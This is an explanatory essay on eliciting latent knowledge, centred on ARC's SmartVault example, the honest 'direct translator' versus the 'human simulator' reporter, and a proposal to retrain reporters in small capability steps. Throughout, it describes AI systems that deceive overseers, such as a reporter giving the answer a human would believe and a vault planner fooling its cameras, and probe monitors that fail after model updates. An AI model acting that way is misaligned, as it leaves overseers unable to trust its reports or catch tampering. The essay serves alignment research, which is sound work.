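# Retraining and rechecking latent-knowledge reporters at each small gain in AI capability

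## What a reporter is and why it has to be rechecked

An AI model can pick up facts about the world that its builders don't know. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting those facts out by training a system to answer questions honestly, even when no human could check the answers. One approach adds a *reporter*, a component that reads the internal state of the model, called the *predictor*, and answers questions about what the predictor knows. A reporter that is honest about one predictor may mislead people about its successor, so some researchers have proposed increasing the predictor's capability in small steps, and updating and retesting the reporter after each one.

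Simply asking the model is less reliable than it sounds. Language models learn by predicting text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short summary by the AI research group EleutherAI, points out that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text may not be true. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe.

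### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (anything the system can move or switch). No human knows how to work all the actuators, so an AI system works them. The system's core is the predictor, which takes in the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries them out. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video this model rates highly.

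This loop relies only on pictures of the diamond. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. The predicted video would look perfect even though the diamond was gone. The vault's own search could also find a plan of this kind, because a plan that fools the camera scores as well as one that stops the thief.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because a clever enough plan may fool any given set of sensors, and because it leaves the owners in an arms race with their own security system. They start instead from the predictor's correct prediction of the video. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the screen goes up, its calculation must take the screen into account somewhere. That is roughly what "knows" means here, though ARC offers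 no formal definition. If somebody could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer that this calculation supports, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

### Training a reporter

The predictor is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, which turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training changes the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones the trainers want. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. Each layer produces intermediate numbers called *activations*. The *representation* is the way these activations encode facts, for instance which pattern stands for the diamond being gone. A *checkpoint* is a version of the model that developers save during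 training or between one model and the next.

In ARC's simplest proposal, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation that works out what is happening in the vault, then branches off to answer questions while the predictor goes on to produce video. People train the reporter on questions with known answers, which they can supply only for situations they understand. So they let a weak AI run the vault, one clumsy enough that any tampering is obvious, and they label what happened. They hope a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly on the hard ones. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already had to build an understanding of the scene, and reading the answer off that understanding may well be the most natural way to answer.

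### Two reporters with the same score

At least two different reporters would do perfectly on such training. One, the *direct translator*, turns the predictor's knowledge into honest answers in human terms. Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which each variable's probability depends on others linked to it. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and reports the matching human value.

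The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that belief as its answer, whether or not it is true.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the actions are simple enough to follow |
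| A thief takes it in plain view | The thief taking it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that plays a film of the room | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The training data contain cases like the first two rows. A human's answer to question *q* about situation *x* is *h*(*x*, *q*), and the loss is the number of training cases where the reporter's answer differs from *h*(*x*, *q*). The trainers include only cases where *h*(*x*, *q*) is true. The direct translator gives that answer because it is true (assuming the predictor has these easy cases right), and the human simulator gives it because a human would. Both have zero loss, so the training data can't distinguish them. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If a hidden theft slips into the data, people will label it "yes, the diamond is there", which raises the direct translator's loss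 but not the human simulator's.

ARC left open which of the two gradient descent would find. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned either to judge correctness or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the difference shows only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. They prove that if training rewards giving the evaluator's best guess, and doesn't favor any particular system among those that perform optimally on the training cases, it may produce the simulator whenever there is some case outside training that the evaluator gets wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns enough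 reward is a simulator.

The first of these theorems establishes a possibility without giving its probability. It also does not cover training methods that can select for the honest system, for example by examining its internal workings. But it means that a perfect record on questions people can answer is not enough to certify a reporter.

### Ontology mismatch and the worst case

All this would matter less if people could read the predictor's variables for themselves. They may not be able to, because the predictor may model the world in concepts that differ from human ones, a problem ARC calls *ontology mismatch*. The standard example is a predictor that tracks atoms while its owners think about diamonds and doors, which Christiano and colleagues consider a useful picture but not a very likely one. A predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from regularities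 about ideas and societies without representing what any individual person believes. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's internal quantities are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation. They cite the large language models of their day as an example, because researchers could recognise some of the structure inside them but also found a lot that they could not.

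With a mismatch of this sort nobody has the dictionary that the direct translator is supposed to embody, so nobody can check a reporter against it. (Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that humans and system share the same variables. Their impossibility result holds even with that help.)

ARC judges proposed solutions by a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans answer questions, in which that training would yield a bad reporter. The failure has to be one in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the knowledge to do better. The builder can object that the story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the objection fails, the strategy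 is rejected, however improbable the breaker's world is.

In one round of the game, the builder suggests penalising complicated reporters, arguing that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only the definitions of some human concepts in the predictor's terms. The breaker responds with a bigger predictor. The human simulator stays the same size because its size depends on the human's model of the world, which hasn't changed. But the translator's definitions can get longer as the predictor's model grows, with no obvious upper limit. Past some point the human simulator is simpler than the translator, and the penalty starts to select for it.

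ARC deliberately chose this severe standard because it fears that a method which works for AI at around human level will break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. A coherent counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it gives little indication of how often the method would fail in practice, so the method may still be worth using.

### Why a passed test does not carry over

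Suppose a reporter has passed every test on predictor *M*<sub>k</sub>, the model at step *k*, and the developers then train a stronger *M*<sub>k+1</sub>. The first problem is that the new training can change how the predictor encodes information, which is more likely to break a direct translator, the honest reporter, than a human simulator. In ARC's illustration, a direct translator might tell whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether two particular variables in the predictor are equal. If further training moves that information elsewhere, or if the predictor starts to model the world in a new way alongside the old one, the check gives meaningless results. A human simulator needs only the part of the predictor that represents the video, so it keeps working through many more changes.

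Experiments show that even much simpler reporters can get worse when the model they read is updated. A linear probe is a basic classifier trained on a network's activations at one layer to judge some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two language models, froze them, and scored them again after routine updates. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, did so in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of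 the loss, so most of the information was still in the activations but was represented differently.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, saw a more drastic version of this in small models, where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information they were meant to read was still there. Refitting a probe does not always fully restore its score. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model learned coding through reinforcement learning, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792.

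Other evidence suggests that a reporter can keep working after the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the changes in AUC on the main test set ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. This may conflict less with Duan's result than it seems to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which phrases harmful and harmless requests in the same alarming words. The steadiest of Duan's four probes also used XSTest, and it had large drops in only 8 percent of cases, against 57 percent for the probe that looked for personal information. How well a reporter keeps working seems to depend a good deal on what it reports,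 which is a reason to test each one rather than assume either outcome.

A steady score can also hide a fault that was there from the start. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. All these experiments scored the probes against labels that were already available, so they can show whether a reporter still works on questions with such labels, but not whether it would reveal the hidden theft.

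The second reason for rechecking is that people can test a reporter only on cases they can judge, and on those cases an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers. This problem gets worse as the predictor improves, because a stronger predictor lets the search find plans that people cannot follow. ARC imagines an attack that uses some fact about transistors, unknown to any human, to corrupt the vault's memory under conditions that look innocent. People cannot label such cases correctly, so the test set for *M*<sub>k+1</sub> has to leave them out. A human simulator could have passed at step *k* without giving a false answer, because nothing the weaker system did could fool anyone. Attached to a stronger predictor, the same reporter would start to give false answers, with no change in itself and no drop in its test score.

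The score is therefore not enough for *revalidation*, which means updating the reporter for a new checkpoint and testing again whether it is honest. The reporter's own history might also help. According to *ELK prize results*, one idea that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rewarded in a 2022 contest was to train a sequence of reporters for successively more powerful predictors and keep the change from each reporter to the next simple.

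## The procedure and the argument for taking small steps

In the plan that the Alignment Research Center summarised after its contest, developers train a series of predictors, *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>N</sub>, each a little more complex than the last, and a matching series of reporters, *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>N</sub>. Together, the two series form the *chain*. Because penalising complicated reporters can select a human simulator, developers let the final reporter be as complicated as necessary and reward simplicity only in the difference between *R*<sub>k</sub> and *R*<sub>k+1</sub>.

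ARC gave prizes to three entries of this kind, by Derek Shiller, by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and by Oam Patel. The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, when the contest opened ARC could describe, for each training strategy it had thought of, a case where the strategy would produce clearly bad answers from a model that had the knowledge to give better ones. The judges gave prizes to entries they thought got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, whether or not they expected the method to work. ARC published a new counterexample to this method along with the results. It also conceded that many of its decisions were fuzzy judgment calls.

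ARC left it to the entrants to publish their own proposals. Its summary treats the three entries as one idea and explains it in three paragraphs, leaving out a lot of practical detail.

### The loop

The summary covers the chain and the reward for small changes. It doesn't say how developers should test a new reporter, or what they should do when one fails. A version that somebody could actually run might go like this:

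1. Train a predictor *M*<sub>1</sub> that is weak enough for people to follow nearly everything it can do. Train *R*<sub>1</sub> on questions they can label, check it as thoroughly as possible, and save both.
2. Train the predictor further, or train a slightly larger one, to get *M*<sub>k+1</sub>. The gain in ability over *M*<sub>k</sub> is the *capability increment*, and it should be small.
3. Start from *R*<sub>k</sub> and adjust it to read the new predictor, with a penalty on how much it changes. The result is *R*<sub>k+1</sub>.
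4. Test *R*<sub>k+1</sub> on questions with known answers, including new ones that played no part in its training.
5. Use the last system that passed, *M*<sub>k</sub> with *R*<sub>k</sub>, as a *trusted auditor*. Have it examine the new predictor and reporter, especially on questions that people cannot label.
6. If the new pair passes, it becomes the trusted pair, and the loop continues from step 2. If it fails, go back to the saved checkpoint and try a smaller increment. If smaller increments fail too, stop there and keep using *M*<sub>k</sub>.

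Some of the intermediate predictors may exist anyway. In a footnote to the original report, Christiano and colleagues say that developers who want a predictor to forecast very sophisticated plans may have to train it in stages on more and more sophisticated plans.

The test in step 4 can rule out a reporter but can't show that it is honest, since a human simulator would pass too. The loop therefore depends heavily on the audit in step 5, which is meant to cover the questions people can't label. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar hope for AI assistants that help people label data, but don't work out the details. They imagine alignment as an "inductive invariant", roughly a property that each round of training preserves, so that people always have trustworthy help against manipulation by a stronger system. As a more modest check, they suggest training reporters that each answer one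 fixed question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. If developers came to trust even one of these, they could require the general reporter to agree with it.

### The argument in bits

The case for small steps depends on comparing the sizes of two changes. A convenient measure is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest exact instructions for producing something. *D*(*B* | *A*) is the length of the shortest instructions that turn reporter *A* into reporter *B*. *T*<sub>k</sub> is the direct translator for predictor *M*<sub>k</sub>, and *H*<sub>k</sub> is the human simulator for it.

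Suppose the current reporter is honest, so *R*<sub>k</sub> = *T*<sub>k</sub>. The developers now need a reporter for *M*<sub>k+1</sub>. Both *T*<sub>k+1</sub> and *H*<sub>k+1</sub> answer all the labelled questions correctly, so only the penalty on change separates them, and the honest one wins if

*D*(*T*<sub>k+1</sub> | *T*<sub>k</sub>) < *D*(*H*<sub>k+1</sub> | *T*<sub>k</sub>).

In words, honesty survives the step if updating the translator takes fewer bits than switching to a simulator. If that holds at every step, and the first reporter was honest, then so is the last. The argument has three premises:

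- Honest start: *R*<sub>1</sub> is the direct translator *T*<sub>1</sub>.
- Small updates: updating the translator never takes more than some number of bits *u*.
- Costly switch: switching to a simulator always takes at least some fixed number of bits *c*, and *c* is larger than *u*.

ARC presents the first two as hopes. It bases the difficulty of the switch on an intuition that turning a translator into a simulator always adds at least a constant amount of complexity, so the honest update must be simpler if neighbouring predictors are similar enough. ARC doesn't try to prove this or estimate the constant.

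An example with made-up numbers shows what the chain is supposed to achieve. Suppose a human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe and the direct translator for the final predictor takes 50,000. Training a reporter for that predictor from scratch, with a penalty on its total length, will produce the simulator because it is 40,000 bits shorter. Suppose instead that we build the translator in 100 updates of 500 bits, the first of which builds *R*<sub>1</sub> from nothing, and assume for now that switching to the simulator always takes the full 10,000 bits.

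| Step | Total length of the honest translator | Honest update at this step | Winner if the penalty is on total length | Winner if the penalty is on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 bits | 500 bits | Translator | Translator |
| 20 | 10,000 bits | 500 bits | Tie | Translator |
| 21 | 10,500 bits | 500 bits | Human simulator | Translator |
| 100 | 50,000 bits | 500 bits | Human simulator | Translator |

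From step 21 on, the honest reporter is longer than the simulator, so a penalty on total length would select the simulator. A penalty on change still selects the honest reporter, because it counts only the bits changed in the current step. The margin is wide, since six equal updates of about 8,300 bits each would be enough with these numbers.

But the updates won't be equal in practice, and the argument fails if even one is too large. If 99 updates take 400 bits each and the remaining one takes 10,400, the total is still 50,000 bits. All but one of the updates are smaller than they would be if all were equal, but at the large one, switching takes fewer bits than staying honest.

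The inequality also compares only two candidates, and there are others. One is the old reporter, left unchanged. Suppose the new training moves some information inside the predictor, but the move matters only in situations that people can't label. The old reporter would still get full marks on the labelled questions without any change, so it would beat the honest update, even though it now reads the wrong place in the situations where people need it. To prevent this, the labelled questions have to test every part of the translation that an increment might disturb, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what has moved. The comparison also has to include reporters that are honest about some things and simulate a human about others.

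There is a practical problem with the measure as well. No general procedure can find the shortest description of something, so developers would have to penalise a stand-in. The pseudocode in Christiano and colleagues' report penalises a reporter's complexity by adding up the squares of its weights and adding a multiple of the sum to the loss. They gave no version for a chain, but the obvious counterpart is to subtract the old reporter's weights first:

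total loss = loss on labelled questions + λ × (sum of squared differences between new and old weights),

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. This is easy to compute. Whether a small difference in weights matches a short description is a separate matter, and the argument in bits doesn't settle it.

### The honest start

ARC's reason to expect *R*<sub>1</sub> to be honest is that, for a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions, because a human simulator doesn't get shorter when the predictor is small.

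This argument is better than any a test could supply, because the two reporters give the same answers about everything such a weak predictor does. We can still distinguish them by size. If *R*<sub>1</sub> answers well using 500 bits, and every simulator needs at least 10,000, then *R*<sub>1</sub> isn't a simulator.

On the other hand, a predictor this simple may not know much. If *M*<sub>1</sub> has no representation of camera tampering, then *R*<sub>1</sub> has nothing to translate about it. Honest answers about tampering then have to be added at a later step, where they must take less computation than simulation.

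If the first reporter is not honest, the chain makes matters worse. Adapting a human simulator to the next predictor requires almost no change, while switching to an honest reporter would require as much change as building a translator, which in the example is up to 50,000 bits. The penalty on change therefore preserves a simulator at least as well as it preserves a translator. An undetected failure at any step is likely to persist through all the later ones, so the loop needs saved checkpoints and a rule for going back to them.

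### What switching would really cost

The premise that most needs checking is that switching from a translator to a simulator takes a large change to the reporter. Christiano and colleagues offer some support for it. They point out that a translator that handles only one narrow kind of question needs the definitions of just a few human concepts, while a simulator needs the whole human model to answer any question well. This suggests that a simulator has to be added all at once, and that training couldn't build one gradually by starting with a single topic.

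The number of extra bits needed to switch from a translator to a simulator is less certain. In the example, describing a simulator from nothing takes 10,000 bits. But every step after the first starts training from a working translator, so the relevant figure is how many *more* bits a simulator needs given everything already there. That figure can't be much over 10,000, since one could always discard the translator and write the simulator fresh, but it could be far lower. The argument needs a lower bound on this figure, and 10,000 is closer to an upper bound.

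The same report illustrates the overlap with a toy case based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change from one moment to the next by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally and one with three cells that moves back and forth. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. The simulator has to store how humans expect objects to behave. Christiano and colleagues argue that this grows more slowly, so the translator is longer when the objects are large enough.

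Now suppose that training already has the translator, which contains the cell pattern for each object. The predictor contains the rules. Running a pattern forward under those rules shows how many cells it has and how it moves, which is most of what humans believe about the object. A simulator built this way would have to store separately only the human beliefs that are vague or wrong. For example, humans have a catch-all category of "active" objects, which they believe grow and shrink at random, with a 10 percent chance of settling down at each step. Storing such beliefs could take a small part of the original 10,000 bits.

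It's unclear how far this carries over to a realistic case, because human beliefs about diamonds and burglars don't follow as neatly from a physical description as the path of a pattern does from the rules of the game. The shortcut also takes a lot of computation, since the reporter has to work out by simulation what it could have looked up. A penalty on running time would therefore discourage it, and Christiano and colleagues recommend combining penalties on length and running time for anyone who had to build a reporter at short notice.

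A reporter may save more by reusing part of the predictor. To predict video well, a predictor has to predict what the people in it will say and do, so it probably contains a model of human beliefs. A reporter could use that model instead of building its own. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. They give it little attention because a reporter prevented from using the predictor's model could still simulate humans on its own, and for a large predictor that may still be simpler than translation.

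That is a good reason when comparing whole reporters. The borrowed model matters much more for a chain, because only the difficulty of switching keeps the reporter honest. A stronger predictor is likely to have a better model of people, and perhaps one that is easier to read, so switching may get easier with each step. The argument works only if the difficulty stays above a fixed level.

In the illustrative example, updates of 500 bits are still safe if overlap and borrowing reduce the number of bits needed to switch from 10,000 to 2,000. If they reduce it to 300, the chain fails at its first update. Developers would then need at least 167 equal steps to make every honest update smaller than a switch, assuming that the honest work can be divided that finely. They could also make switching take more bits by keeping the reporter from using the predictor's model of people. ARC objected that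 the reporter could still build its own simulator, but in a chain that would take many bits, so methods that fail when developers train a single reporter from scratch could be useful here. Nobody seems to have measured how many bits a real reporter needs to switch, and without at least a rough figure developers can't tell whether a given increment is small enough.

### The same view among machine-learning researchers

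ARC says the proposal is close to an optimistic view that it considers common among machine-learning researchers, though it doesn't name anyone who holds it. On this view, developers can make a system honest early in training, and it will stay honest because that takes only small updates, while becoming dishonest would take a bigger one.

The common view is about the whole system under ordinary training, with no separate reporter and no audit between steps. It also uses a different measure of update size, at least implicitly. Under gradient descent, a small update is a small change in the weights, which may not have a short description. If a network already contains both an honest translation and a model of what people believe, changing a few connections might be enough to make it output the second instead of the first. That update would be small by either measure, but the network would no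 longer report honestly.

Even if switching is hard, both versions still work only if every honest update is small. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that starts to model the world in a second, very different way, so the honest reporter suddenly needs a new translation.

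## How a new way of predicting can break the chain

The chain relies on neighbouring predictors being similar. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a pair of predictors that make almost identical predictions but need very different translators. Suppose a predictor has been improving steadily within one *prediction mode*, meaning one distinct way of modelling the world, and further training adds a second. The predictor runs both and averages the results:

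prediction = (1 − *w*) × old mode's prediction + *w* × new mode's prediction,

where *w* is the weight on the new mode. At *w* = 0.001 the output is almost the same as before. Training can then raise *w* smoothly towards 1, and nobody who watches only the predictions will see a break. But the predictor now stores some of what it knows in a second form. A direct translator has to read both forms, so it needs a whole second translator as soon as *w* rises above zero.

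### Two ways to model the same grid

ARC's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One way to predict the grid is to store every cell and apply this rule repeatedly, which gives exact answers but takes a lot of computation.

The other way is to keep track of objects. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. Christiano (2022) explains in *Finding gliders in the game of life* that, in empty space, it returns to the same shape every four steps, one square to the right and one down. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a model with gliders, "still life" that doesn't change, "soup" that keeps changing as if at random, and rules for what happens when they meet. To predict where a lone glider will be after four million steps, a model like this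 shifts it a million squares right and a million down, while the cell mode has to update the grid four million times.

A predictor with limited computing power might well use both modes, but there is no obvious halfway point between them. A reporter that reads the cell mode finds a glider by searching the grid for the five-cell pattern. In the glider mode, the same glider is an entry in a list and its cells don't appear, so the definitions in the first translator don't help to find it.

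The glider example shows only that modes can be discrete, because a list of gliders is easy to read. For the chain to break, translating the new mode must also take more bits than simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues describe how this could happen even for a simple question, such as how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the translator needs one set of definitions to get to people, and each extra layer, such as molecules, atoms or fields, may add more. They concede that this room example isn't very realistic, but think translation may already be quite complex for existing deep learning models.

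### The chain at step 60

Take the earlier example, with 100 honest updates of 500 bits each and a human simulator that takes 10,000 bits. Suppose that at step 60 all the training goes into a new mode, so the old translator needs no change. Some labelled questions now depend on the new mode, and an honest translator for it takes 15,000 bits. Three reporters would answer every labelled question correctly:

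| Reporter at step 60 | Bits changed | What the old mode knows | What the new mode knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old translator plus a second translator | 15,000 | Honest answers | Honest answers |
| Old translator plus a human simulator for the new mode | 10,000 | Honest answers | What a human would believe |
| A human simulator for everything | Slightly over 10,000 | What a human would believe | What a human would believe |

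The penalty on change selects the mixed reporter. The complete simulator would require only a few more bits of change, to disconnect the old translator. ARC expects mixed reporters like this, which translate or simulate depending on how the predictor represents the relevant knowledge.

ARC's account of the counterexample ends there, but the problem gets worse if we continue it. From step 61 the reporter contains a working human simulator. When the old mode next changes, updating its translator takes the usual 500 bits, while sending those questions to the simulator might take only 20. This assumes the simulator reads the predicted video, which both modes help to produce. The chain depended on switching to a simulator taking many more bits than updating the translator, which is no longer true after step 60. The same penalty that kept the reporter honest for 59 steps would now help to replace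 the remaining translator with the simulator.

The mixture may also appear later than the new mode. While *w* is tiny, the old translator still gets nearly every labelled question right, and keeping it unchanged adds no bits. It then gives honest answers from the old mode but leaves out any information found only in the new one. The reporter has to account for the new mode only once enough labelled questions depend on it to outweigh the penalty.

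Smaller steps don't solve this. With 200 steps, the ordinary updates shrink to 250 bits, and the new mode might enter at half the weight. With 1,000 steps, the ordinary updates would be 50 bits each. In both cases the second translator still takes 15,000 bits, because the definitions needed to read a mode don't depend on how heavily the predictor relies on it.

Developers could try dividing the translator instead of the predictor's training. They could freeze the predictor at step 60 and teach the reporter one topic at a time, in 30 updates of 500 bits. A simulator needs its whole human model before it can answer well on any topic, so training would favor the honest update each time. This repair seems promising where each topic takes so few bits to translate. The breaker's counterexample is the room full of people, where even a single narrow question takes more bits to translate than to simulate.

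The counterexample also assumes that the new way of predicting appears more or less all at once. If training builds it piece by piece, and a reporter can translate each piece separately, smaller steps do help. Whether this happens depends on how networks reorganise during training, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How a mixed reporter would look in tests

A mixed reporter correctly answers every question that people can label. It might also pass a much harder test, in which the developers stage a theft behind a screen that plays a film of the room and keep the truth out of the training data. A pure human simulator would fail this test, but the mixed reporter would correctly report that the diamond is gone if the old mode represents staged thefts of this sort.

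The developers would have good reason to be impressed, but they would be wrong to trust the reporter on everything. Later the vault's search finds the attack that relies on an unknown fact about transistors, which only the new mode represents. The reporter gives the answer a human would believe, which is that the diamond is safe. The staged theft had tested the reporter's honesty only about the old mode.

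Developers could look for two signs. One is the size of the update, which at step 60 is 20 times the usual. That is large enough to justify an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the reporter is honest, since a fully honest update would have been 30 times the usual. The other sign is disagreement between the modes. Where both modes represent the same fact, developers could switch off one mode at a time and ask the same question each time. If a theft is hidden, the two answers should differ. But a new mode is most dangerous where it represents facts that the old mode doesn't, and in those cases there is nothing to compare.

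### If the predictor has its own translator

The predictor may already contain a translator between its modes. ARC imagines a predictor that simulates some parts of the grid as cells and others as gliders. When it needs more detail about an important region, it has to turn the gliders there into cells. A reporter could use that translator to convert the new mode's contents into the old form, which it can already read. The honest update would then need only enough bits to find the translator and connect to it, perhaps a few hundred.

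ARC answers that training may never produce the converter. Training rewards the predictor for better predictions, and the bits a converter would use could improve the new mode instead. The counterexample already concerns cases where direct translation is more complex than either mode. ARC thinks it's easy to also assume that the converter would be a worse use of those bits. The new mode would then keep improving until it replaced the old mode entirely.

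This answer is good enough for ARC's game but much weaker as a forecast. In the Game of Life the converter is tiny, since it only has to store the shape of a glider at each of its four steps. A predictor can average two finished predictions without a converter, but it will need something like one if it combines its modes while still working out a scene. Developers who found a converter would have some reason to think the honest update was small.

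### Requiring continuous answers

Another prizewinning proposal in the ARC contest, by Sam Marks, also relies on continuity. It keeps a single predictor and requires its reporter to give similar answers about similar situations, whereas the chain needs small changes between one predictor and the next.

ARC illustrates this with a series of robberies in which a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond still in its place. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first robbery, 0.5 seconds in the second, 0.25 in the third and so on. In the tenth, it takes about 0.002 seconds and goes up entirely between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly the same event, so the direct translator describes them in nearly the same way. The human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine but suddenly reports it safe in the tenth, because that is the first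 robbery a human viewer would miss. A penalty on sudden changes of answer should therefore count against the simulator.

To apply the penalty, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed between two situations. The distance between the predictor's activations works only if the predictor encodes the world continuously. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but may completely change the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, and the human simulator could easily look smoother.

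Developers might train the predictor to use a smoother encoding, such as one that changes continuously over time, but it's unclear whether such an encoding exists in general. The world also contains abrupt changes. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can make its position a few seconds from now jump. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator when it published the results. Marks's proposal can fail on a single fixed predictor with only one mode, so the two objections are independent. A better measure of continuity would therefore not repair the chain.

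### Explaining the model at every training step

The chain has the smallest possible steps when developers update their account of the model every time training changes it. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Paul Christiano described a version of this that replaces the reporter with an *explanation*, a formal argument for why the model behaves as it does. The explanation must be specific enough to show whether the model predicts a smiling face on camera because it inferred that a person is standing there or because it inferred that someone will tamper with the camera.

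*Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how an explanation could serve the purpose of a reporter. Christiano imagines scientists who know nothing about the grid except what two sensors, A and B, record. The sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If they were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of time steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01 percent of time steps, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces it. The model fills a grid at random with 10 percent of the cells alive, applies the game's rules, and outputs what the sensors would record.

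An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument includes the chance of a glider appearing, which is about 0.004 percent per cell. If nothing is in its way, the glider passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This rough estimate explains a large part of the pattern. It also lets the scientists test any new case where both sensors fire, by checking inside the model whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear. If both are true, a glider caused the readings; otherwise, something else did.

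The test uses no human answers, so a human simulator has nothing to imitate. But it has other difficulties, such as the *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The argument above covers only gliders that form by chance at the start, so it doesn't apply if a glider from a gun passes both sensors. The test would flag that case as an anomaly even though a glider was there. Christiano has some ideas for fixing this but isn't sure they work, and he accepts that an anomaly detector alone would not solve ELK.

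#### The condition on each step

The people who use an explanation don't have to understand it, so it can be as large as the model. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Christiano hopes for an explanation with at most 175 billion. Developers could then search for the explanation alongside the model. If training worked by trying random changes to the model and keeping those that helped, the search would be affordable under a simple condition. Given a good explanation *E*<sub>N</sub> of the model *M*<sub>N</sub> at training step *N*,

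size of change from *E*<sub>N</sub> to *E*<sub>N+1</sub> ≤ size of change from *M*<sub>N</sub> to *M*<sub>N+1</sub>.

Random search takes more tries to find a larger change. If the explanation never has to change by more than the model did, finding the new explanation should therefore take no longer than finding the new model. Christiano thinks gradient descent is harder to analyse, but that the approach would probably work there if it works for random search.

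The reporter chain compared an honest update with a switch to simulation, while this condition compares the explanation's update with the model's own. A new way of predicting is a problem for both because a small change to the model can require a lot of new explanation.

Christiano again uses the Game of Life as a counterexample, this time to the size condition. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining one regularity in the grid's behavior may require describing a particular 250-cell pattern. The explanation of a simple system can be longer than the system, with no upper limit. Even a glider takes more bits to describe than the rules do, so gradient descent that adds a little explanation for each small piece of the model can't be relied on to find gliders.

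#### A search in place of small updates

Gliders affect the sensors only because the model runs a grid large enough for them to appear by chance. The probability is 0.004 percent per cell, or about one glider in every 25,000 cells. A search of random patches of grid will find gliders about as quickly as the model does. Christiano therefore suggests setting the limit by the computation needed to find *and run* the model, which allows a search that takes less computation than a single run. A structure too rare for such a search to find would also be too rare to affect the model's predictions much.

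This cleverly avoids the problem for structures that arise by chance. It is less clear how it helps with a second mode that training has built over many steps, because a random search is not guaranteed to find that mode's 15,000-bit translator. Christiano claimed only that the limit looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample.

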